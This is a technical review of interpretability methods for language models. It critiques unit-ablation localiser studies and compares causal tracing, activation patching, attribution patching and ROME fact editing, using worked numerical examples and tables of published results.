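Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by contrasting sentences with lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the same contrast on 18 models, using 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. Each unit was one coordinate of the residual stream after one transformer block (a round of attention followed by an MLP), so a Llama model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per block has 131,072 units. They ranked each model's units by Welch's t-statistic and took the top 1% as its language network.

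Researchers removed the language units from ten models and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size from the remaining units. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units produced almost nothing but repetitions of "fool". With a random 1% of its units removed instead, it continued "jumps over the lazy dog" as usual. Removing as few as 0.125% of the units, about 164 in the Llama example, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size (the drop divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.8 for selected units and 0.1 for random ones.

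On new inputs, the selected units also responded most to sentences, and more to natural language than to arithmetic, computer code or random characters. Randomly chosen units responded differently. This is good evidence for the test's first premise, that the selected units match the target.

Support for a specialised network is weaker. The three benchmarks all test language, so they can't show whether other abilities survived. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite such evidence for people, since patients with damage confined to the language areas can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's thoughts. A model that can only write "fool" has lost much more than grammar. Scores for judging whether a sentence is acceptable and for judging its sentiment fell much further than scores on two tests of inference, which might mean that inference relies on other units. But scores would also drop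 only slightly on a task where the model was already close to guessing.

The random control may also be too weak, because of the large coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in some models. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component, typically by dividing by the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100. The root mean square is 1.86. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces the root mean square to 1, so every other coordinate reaches the next component 1.86 times as large as before. The t-statistic ignores scale, so it neither favours nor excludes such coordinates, but a random 1% of units usually won't include any particular one.

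### Agreement

Researchers began looking for grammar, a narrower target than language, in single units before the localiser studies. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* recounts that Lakretz and colleagues used ablation in 2019 to find units for grammatical number in an older kind of network, and that Durrani and colleagues found sets of units in 2020 that predict a word's part of speech. However, finding units that predict part of speech supports only the first premise.

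The agreement study also removed the units it found. It used a collection of sentence pairs, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers chose units using half of the pairs, set them to zero, and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the remaining pairs. Guessing would score 50%. They repeated this in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, with four random sets of units as the control. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over all the models and all 67 phenomena, most of which don't involve agreement.

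| Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Removing the selected 0.5% of units did more than five times the damage of removing the same number at random. At 5%, it did about a fifth more damage. Increasing the share from 1% to 5% added 7.6 points of damage for the selected units but 11.0 for the random ones, so the gap narrowed mainly because random removal became much more harmful.

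There are several likely reasons. The units between the top 1% and the top 5% match the target less well, so removing them is more like removing ordinary units. The damage from removing ordinary units also grows as more are removed. In a model with 28 layers and 3,072 coordinates per layer, removing 5% takes out about 154 coordinates in every layer, and each layer receives the output of the damaged layers before it.

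A larger random set is also more likely to include a unit the model can't work without. If 30 of a model's units were essential for everything it does, a random 0.5% of the units would include at least one of them 14% of the time, a random 1% would include one 26% of the time, and a random 5% would include one 79% of the time. Finally, accuracy can only fall so far, so a model that already fails on sentence pairs because it can barely process English has fewer correct answers left to lose when its grammar units are removed. The study's averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, a comparison at 5% is a poor test of whether the selected units are special.

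The losses also varied widely between models. When the top 1% was removed, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.7, but DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.8. The other four lost between 3.9 and 5.5 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points instead of 7.6.

When the researchers replaced the ablated units' values with a mean instead of zero, ablating the selected 1% lowered performance by 7.88 points, about the same as before. But the drop in the control, where a random 1% was ablated, rose from 1.68 points to 5.82. They describe the mean as taken over all units in all layers, which suggests a single number for the whole model instead of each unit's own average. In five models this number was so close to zero that replacing the selected units' values with it was practically the same as setting them to zero. The larger drop in the control therefore probably came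 from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Using each unit's own mean would have been a fairer test.

The study's main claim is that different kinds of agreement share units. The overlap between the top 1% of units for two phenomena from different agreement categories, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement, averaged 15 to 23%. Overlap with phenomena unrelated to agreement was 6 to 8%. But the researchers also looked for units that respond to a wrong word in a grammatical sentence, and these overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected about a word.

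The researchers tested the effect of ablating each set of units only on the phenomenon used to select it. They did not remove the subject–verb units and test determiner–noun agreement, which would show whether the overlap affects the model's performance, and they acknowledge that their evidence about sharing is mainly correlational. Overlap alone is a poor guide to importance here. When the researchers repeated the selection on the other half of the sentences, between 63% and 95% of the units reappeared, depending on the phenomenon, but ablation did not have a larger effect on the phenomena with the most consistent units.

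### Theory of mind and arithmetic

The localiser has been much less successful for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, and for the "multiple demand" network, a set of brain regions that become more active as a task gets harder. Removing 1% of the units had the expected specific effect in only four of the ten models for theory of mind and three for multiple demand.

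A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found even less. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind, it contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about false photographs. In a false-belief story, someone might leave her keys in a bowl and not see another person move them. In a false-photograph story, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both require keeping track of outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. To find units for multiple demand, it contrasted hard sums with easy ones.

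They then set three groups of units to zero, each 1% of the total: those with the highest activation, those with the lowest, and random ones, drawn 15 times. They scored the models on three benchmarks of false-belief reasoning and three of mathematics. Across these benchmarks, removing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the controls. On MATH, a set of text-only mathematics problems, removing the lowest units did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units chosen with sums did more damage than those chosen with stories about beliefs, which is close to the opposite of a double dissociation.

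Jamaa and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on the localiser. They do, but the low-activation group is an imperfect control. Coordinates of the residual stream can be negative, so unless a ranking uses absolute values, its lowest units may be strongly negative rather than near zero. Changing a unit from −50 to zero disturbs the stream as much as changing it from 50 to zero. If the ranking uses the contrast between conditions, the lowest units are those that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and these might well matter for mathematics too.

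Ten stories per condition is also very few. Suppose a unit's average activation differs between the two kinds of story by half a standard deviation. With $n$ stories of each kind, its t-statistic will be around

$$t \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2/n}}$$

which is 1.1 for ten stories and 5.5 for the 240 inputs of each kind in the language localiser. But if a unit doesn't distinguish the stories at all, chance alone gives it a t above about 2.6 one time in a hundred when $n$ is 10. In a model with 131,072 units, that would be roughly 1,300 units, enough to fill the entire top 1%. A moderately selective unit could easily rank below them. Only units with very strong preferences would reliably make the list.

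In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the localiser with a much larger set of items. They took four designs that had worked in brain imaging, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement, and had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition. They report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units and contrast it with the lack of strong evidence in earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues. The earlier failures may therefore partly reflect poor selection of units. But the new study also changed the kinds of story, so the number of items may not be the only cause of the improvement.

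Tsvilodub and colleagues investigated whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They call their evidence for shared machinery suggestive. If they are right, removing theory-of-mind units should also harm pragmatics, and a researcher who used pragmatics as a control task would wrongly count that harm as off-target damage.

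### Lesions that imitate aphasia

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) wanted a damaged model to make the same mistakes as people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and a standard clinical test in which patients name 175 pictures. The test sorts responses into correct answers and six kinds of error, including semantic errors (calling peas "corn") and neologisms (calling a tractor "sassd").

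They perturbed the units' weights instead of ablating the units in the strict sense. They picked one of the model's 40 layers and between 10% and 100% of its 5,120 units, and multiplied every weight attached to those units by $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Noise this strong reverses the sign of 18 to 31% of the affected weights. For each of 278 patients, they searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level for the one that best reproduced the patient's mix of responses. Counting the best of 50 random runs, they matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of the patients.

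As a check, the researchers repeated the search with units selected by a localiser, using the median of 20 runs instead of the best. The selected units matched 58.3% of patients and random units matched 59.4%. The paper is inconsistent about the figure for random units, since a table elsewhere gives 62.9% for those 20 runs and 59.4% for all 50. By either figure, the selected units did no better than random ones.

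This is weak evidence against specialised units. When the researchers disturbed half of a layer, a random set included about half of the selected units, and when they disturbed all of it, the two sets were identical. Their localiser also compared naming one picture with naming others, with no condition without naming, so it would have favoured units that distinguish a tractor from a pear over units that matter for naming in general. Because they chose the damage separately for each patient, a different amount of noise could make up for a less important set of units.

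The kind of damage matters too. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, the results varied by 5.3% between random sets of units when the researchers added noise, and by 9.5% or 23.6%, depending on the method, when they set weights to zero. They take the 23.6% as a sign that some sets of units are critical and others redundant. Adding noise may obscure differences between sets that ablation would reveal.

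Averaged over all amounts of damage, the model named 72% of the pictures correctly when the damage was in its last layer, but only 20% when it was in the first. Yang and colleagues stress that matching a patient's errors doesn't mean the model fails for the same reasons as the patient. They cite a 2026 study by Roll and colleagues in which damage to five text-only models mostly produced symptom patterns unlike those of human aphasia.

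### Entity cells

The narrowest target in this group is a single person, place or thing. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that act like grandmother cells. They took 200 well-known entities, including people, cities and films, and gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

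They standardised each neuron's activations against 399 generic prompts, and from the resulting values $z$ they computed a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores high if it is strongly active whenever the entity appears, whatever the prompt asks about it. For each entity, the highest-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate cell. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

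The paper lists 100 attributes for such prompts but reports using only two prompts per entity, which makes the score unreliable. Suppose one neuron has $z$ values of 8 and 12. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so it scores 50. Another neuron has values of 3.0 and 3.1. Its mean is 3.05 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so it scores 186, although it responds much less strongly. With only two prompts and several hundred thousand neurons, some neurons will have two values this close by chance.

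The score doesn't compare one entity with another, so a neuron that responded to every American president would be as stable for Obama as one that responded only to him. In practice, the method found different neurons for most entities, but Japan and the Empire of Japan share one, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers took their measurements at the last word of each name, which is the same within each pair, so these shared neurons may be responding to the word. That can't be true of every neuron the method found, because the top neuron for Paris stayed the same when the name was written in other languages and scripts, and the top neuron for the FBI was the same for the acronym and the full name.

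To test whether the model uses a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by a number $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to −3. The cell for Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. At $\alpha = -3$, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale anchored with its answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed the test, which required that lowering $\alpha$ cause a substantial loss specific to the cell's entity without making the model collapse. The cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and China were among those that failed.

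Ablation usually means setting $\alpha = 0$, which removes the neuron's contribution $a\,w_{out}$. Setting $\alpha = -3$ replaces that contribution with $-3a\,w_{out}$. This moves the residual stream four times as far as ablation would and adds a strong signal in the opposite direction from the one that normally accompanies Obama's name. This is mostly what Li and Janson call spoofing. The experiment shows that the neuron can block the model's recall of Obama, but the model might manage fairly well if the neuron contributed nothing. The paper presents the experiment as a test of necessity, but it does not establish that the neuron is necessary.

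The Trump questions test for off-target damage, and the selected neuron causes very little. But these questions only control for the entity, and the third premise also needs a control for the neuron. Multiplying the second-ranked neuron for Obama, or a random layer 2 neuron with similar activation, by −3 would show whether the selected neuron is special. Without that comparison, it's also hard to tell how many of the 131 would have passed by chance.

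A second experiment partly addresses this gap by activating neurons. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at that token to an average over many entities. They then raised a single neuron's activation and checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer by this standard when it saw the real name. The model succeeded on 1.8% of these with the average alone, 1.8% when they also activated another entity's neuron, and 63.3% when they activated the correct entity's neuron instead. Using five neurons instead of one made almost no difference: 42 of 79 entities passed with five, compared with 41 with one.

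This is the strongest result in the paper, because the wrong-cell control shows that activating an arbitrary entity cell isn't enough. The model treats X as though it were Obama, an induced error that could count as misrepresentation under Harding's third criterion. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths of activation, from the cell's usual value to 200 times its usual distance from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this is optimistic. A cell pushed that far outside its normal range may have effects that it never has in ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't show that the cell holds the facts about Obama, since it may only give later layers access to them.

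In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron as in the base model, and 123 cells passed the ablation check. Results were much weaker in other models.

| Model | Cells that passed the ablation check, out of 200 | Of these, cells that also passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
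| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Among cells that passed the first check, OLMo's passed the injection test about as often as Qwen's. But in the OLMo example, reversing the target's cell also harmed the control entity. In Llama and Mistral, seven out of eight cells that seemed to matter in the first check failed the injection test. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the Qwen family, gave a noisy result for Obama and Trump, so the researchers used London and Paris as their example instead.

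### What separates the successes from the failures

Ablation can do harm without a narrow target, but a narrow target makes the result easier to interpret. The broadest contrast, sentences against non-words, led to the most damage, but its result is the hardest to interpret because almost everything a language model does involves language. The Obama cell is at the other extreme, with a large effect on one person and hardly any on another. Theory of mind is a difficult target because a question about a false belief also tests whether the model can follow a story, remember who moved what, and choose between written answers. Removing units that do any of these things will lower the score, which may be why units chosen with sums did so much harm.

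The small contrast set probably explains part of the failure with theory of mind. The language localiser had 240 inputs of each kind and the agreement study had 500, while Jamaa and colleagues had ten stories of each kind. The result improved when Tsvilodub and colleagues used many more. None of these studies varied only the number of inputs. Running the same localiser on the same models with 10, 50 and 200 stories would be an easy way to measure the effect. More inputs wouldn't have helped the aphasia study, because its contrast didn't isolate naming.

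The evidence on set size is better because the agreement study varied it directly. Its selected units stood out clearly at 0.5% and 1%, but barely at 5%. In the aphasia study, where the smallest set was 10% of a layer, they didn't stand out at all. A small set isn't sufficient, though, since Jamaa and colleagues removed only 1% and still found no advantage for the selected units.

The differences between models are the hardest to explain. With the same sentences, the same score and the same share of units, the damage to grammar ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data might explain why their cells are clearest in Qwen2.5, but they don't test this. Alternatively, some models may represent a feature along directions that mix many units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* mentions this as a limitation of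 its method, since ranking single units would miss such a direction. DeepSeek might then have a mechanism for agreement that is as specific as Gemma's but can't be captured by any list of its top units.

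## Causal tracing and activation patching on the same question

Causal tracing and activation patching are the two most common ways to look for the important parts of a network without first ranking its units. Both copy activations from one run of a model into another and measure the effect on the answer. Because they need no similarity score, they can find a mechanism that no list of top units would contain. Their results can contradict those of an ablation on the same network, because restoring an activation is a different test from removing it.

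### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a language model recalls facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure has three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
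2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt mentions, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, she adds the same noise but resets the state at one token in one layer to its clean value. The later layers compute as usual. She repeats this for every combination of token and layer.

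The effect of a state $h$ is the probability that its restoration brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

To compare facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) divides the gain in probability from restoring a state by the drop caused by the noise, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the probability of "Seattle" after a similar prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one state raised it to 0.600, the recovered share would be 0.599/0.922, or 65%.

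Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the output, recovered much of that loss, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that state. A second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, was a surprise. Restoring that single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

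Meng and colleagues then combined restoration with removal by restoring a clean state at that token while holding the outputs of later MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so these states seem to act through the middle-layer MLPs. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not reduce the effect in this way. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

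Causal tracing usually doesn't isolate a single layer. As Hase and colleagues explain, researchers normally restore several adjacent layers together, often five or ten, so a peak at layer 15 marks the centre of a band of layers.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces the noise with a second prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one example is the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher can copy activations in either direction:

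- She can run the Louvre prompt and insert an activation from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation was enough to bring back "Rome". This is called denoising.
- She can run the Colosseum prompt and insert an activation from the Louvre run. If "Rome" disappears, the model needed the original activation. This is called noising, although neither direction has to involve noise.

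Noising is like resampling, except that the researcher chooses the other input instead of drawing it at random. Her choice determines what she can find. The Louvre prompt shares its language and grammar with the Colosseum prompt, so patching between them reveals the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. The Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, so patching reveals the parts that deal with language, which ablation can't separate from those that deal with the landmark.

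Because of this control, patching misses whatever the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, that ask which country the person leads. Patching between them can find where the model distinguishes the two people, but not the components that establish that the answer should be a country.

Causal tracing does not need a second prompt, but adding noise gives a cruder contrast than using a matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend matched prompts and warn that the result of causal tracing depends heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model could sometimes produce the right answer without any state being restored, so restoring one would have no error to correct.

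### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why removal and restoration can give different results. Suppose units A and B both have activation 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends only on them. The output of an OR circuit is 1 if either unit is on, while an AND circuit requires both.

| Circuit | Remove A from the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
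|---|---|---|
| OR: either unit is enough | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| AND: the network needs both | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |

In the OR circuit, a researcher who ablates A alone concludes that A doesn't matter, while one who restores A concludes that it explains everything. In the AND circuit, the conclusions are reversed. All four measurements are correct, but the results differ because B is on during ablation and off during restoration.

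This can be made exact. Let $f(a, b)$ be the output for given activations of A and B. Then

$$\text{effect of removal} = f(1,1) - f(0,1), \qquad \text{effect of restoration} = f(1,0) - f(0,0)$$

Subtracting the effect of restoration from the effect of removal gives

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0)$$

which is −1 for the OR circuit and +1 for the AND circuit. If the output is the average of the two units, it is 0, and each method assigns A half of the effect. The two methods therefore disagree only when A's effect depends on the state of B. A researcher who runs both learns something about how the units interact that neither experiment would tell her alone.

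In real transformers, backup attention heads that can take over from one another resemble an OR circuit, and a head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND circuit. To find a pair of backup units by ablation, the researcher has to remove both at once, but each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and therefore about 4.7 million pairs. With restoration, the researcher can find each backup unit in a single run.

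Restoration can miss components in circuits with several steps. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer to turn the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron recovers "Prize" because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. A state found by causal tracing may therefore only pass on an answer that earlier layers computed.

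The same reasoning explains how one restored state could recover so much in GPT-2 XL. Answering a question about the Space Needle depends on both the building and what the prompt asks about it. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the building's name, so the other input to the AND circuit was intact. If they had corrupted the whole prompt, restoring the same state might have recovered much less.

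### What the methods need and what they cost

| | Ablating the top-ranked units | Causal tracing | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A target and a similarity score | One prompt that the model answers correctly, and a noise level | Two matched prompts with different answers |
| Usual granularity | Single units or small sets | A whole state, or a band of layers | Anything from a whole state to a unit or direction |
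| Runs per prompt, after any ranking | One for each set removed | One for each token and layer | One for each place patched |
| Meaning of a positive result | The network needs these units, given the replacement value | This state is enough to bring back the answer, given the intact words | Noising: the network needs this activation. Denoising: it is enough. Both concern only what differs between the prompts |

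A matched pair may be hard to construct for a broad target. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score a chatbot's answers, takes its pairs from the preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and recommends zero ablation when no pair exists. Ablation also makes it easier to measure off-target damage. If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", the researcher still doesn't know whether the model uses the same place for every other city. The average peak over 1,000 facts suggests that it does, so the traced site seems to be a general stage in recalling facts, which makes it a poor candidate for a "Seattle" unit.

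The number of runs becomes a problem when patching small components. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, so tracing every state takes 252 restoration runs. GPT-2 small is a much smaller model, but patching each of its 36,864 MLP neurons separately would take 36,864 runs for every pair of prompts, even at a single token. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with whole layers and narrowing down. Once tracing has found the layer and token worth searching, a similarity ranking could help narrow the search to individual neurons.

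Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses it to choose the neurons whose ablation was described earlier. It estimates the effect of patching a neuron as

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of performance and the derivative is its rate of change as the neuron's activation $a$ changes. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every neuron at once.

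The estimate fails when the derivative changes between the two activations. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, and $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the derivative at $a = 3$ is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Integrated-gradient methods, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes, average the derivative over the path between the two activations. Here the derivative is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which matches the actual change.

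The simple estimate fails more often in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the estimate gave the largest positive effect for directional changes to the input, but exact patching found a negative effect for these changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) mentions one remedy, measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the other estimates.

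### Tracing as a guide to storage

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that a name such as "Space Needle" leads to a new answer, such as "Paris". On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Success in editing a traced layer is evidence that tracing found where the model stores its facts, but only if edits elsewhere work less well.

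Hase and colleagues checked this for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each fact in nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with strong tracing effects. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

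ROME succeeds so often that there is little variation to explain. Its average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing facts and strengthening them. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in these tests. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance was left to explain. It did relatively well when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost the same setup as a tracing experiment.

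They conclude that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, whereas an edit in another layer may override that information. They got the same result when they located facts by zeroing representations, so ablation was no better as a guide to editing. *Weight Patching* (2026) addresses the gap between where a fact is used and where it is stored by intervening on weights instead of activations.

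Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example of what overriding might look like. They used ROME to edit layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that it completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate only at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" had taken the lead by layer 24. If the edit had just replaced the stored country, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

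Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on wording. They asked the same model for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle in several ways:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
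| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

These are a few hand-picked prompts, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper study. The traced layers fall in the same broad region as the average peak that Meng and colleagues found, and Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. The results therefore fit a claim about the middle of the network, but not the claim that tracing one prompt identifies the layer that stores its fact.

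### Dormant pathways

Patching along a direction raises a further problem. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the researcher can replace only the part of an activation $a$ that lies along it:

$$a' = a + \big(v \cdot (a_{\text{source}} - a)\big)\,v$$

A researcher might take the direction $v$ from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns $v$ by trying patches and adjusting the direction until the patches produce the intended answer.

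Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output. Its three units have activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant (always 0). Only unit 3 carries the number to the output.

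We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the original state (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly because the difference in unit 1 activates unit 2, even though the patch doesn't change unit 3, the only unit that normally matters.

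Ablating single units in this network gives the right answer. Zeroing unit 1 or unit 2 leaves the output at 1, while zeroing unit 3 reduces it to 0. But removing the direction $v$ fails in the same way as patching along it. The state becomes (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. The problem therefore comes from choosing a direction that mixes units with different roles, and it affects ablation along that direction as much as patching.

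Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the task of naming who receives a gift. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's scores. At 100% the lead is gone, and above that the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Activation patched | Reduction in preference | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
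|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS learned in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the reduction disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. A direction can easily have such a part, because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the layer's activations have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. They regard the direction in the residual stream as faithful to the model's own computation. They also suggest that a ROME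 edit can work by creating a dormant pathway, which would explain why edits succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights cancel out, so a faithful direction may well include some of that variation. They apply the test to unit 3 of the toy network, the one that carries the number. When they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, they calculate that the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject even the right answer.

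That figure depends on how one scales the remaining part. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the patch give 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. The test still doesn't separate the two directions, because the dormant one also passes after the same rescaling. A network with a single output has only one direction that can affect it, and every candidate reduces to that direction. A real MLP layer has hundreds of such directions, so the test can be more informative there.

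Their other main objection is that the evidence is weak. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, while their own studies often report success rates near 85%, and they interpret such a low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This seems right for comparing parts of a circuit, but it doesn't explain why part of an MLP should have a much larger effect than the whole MLP.

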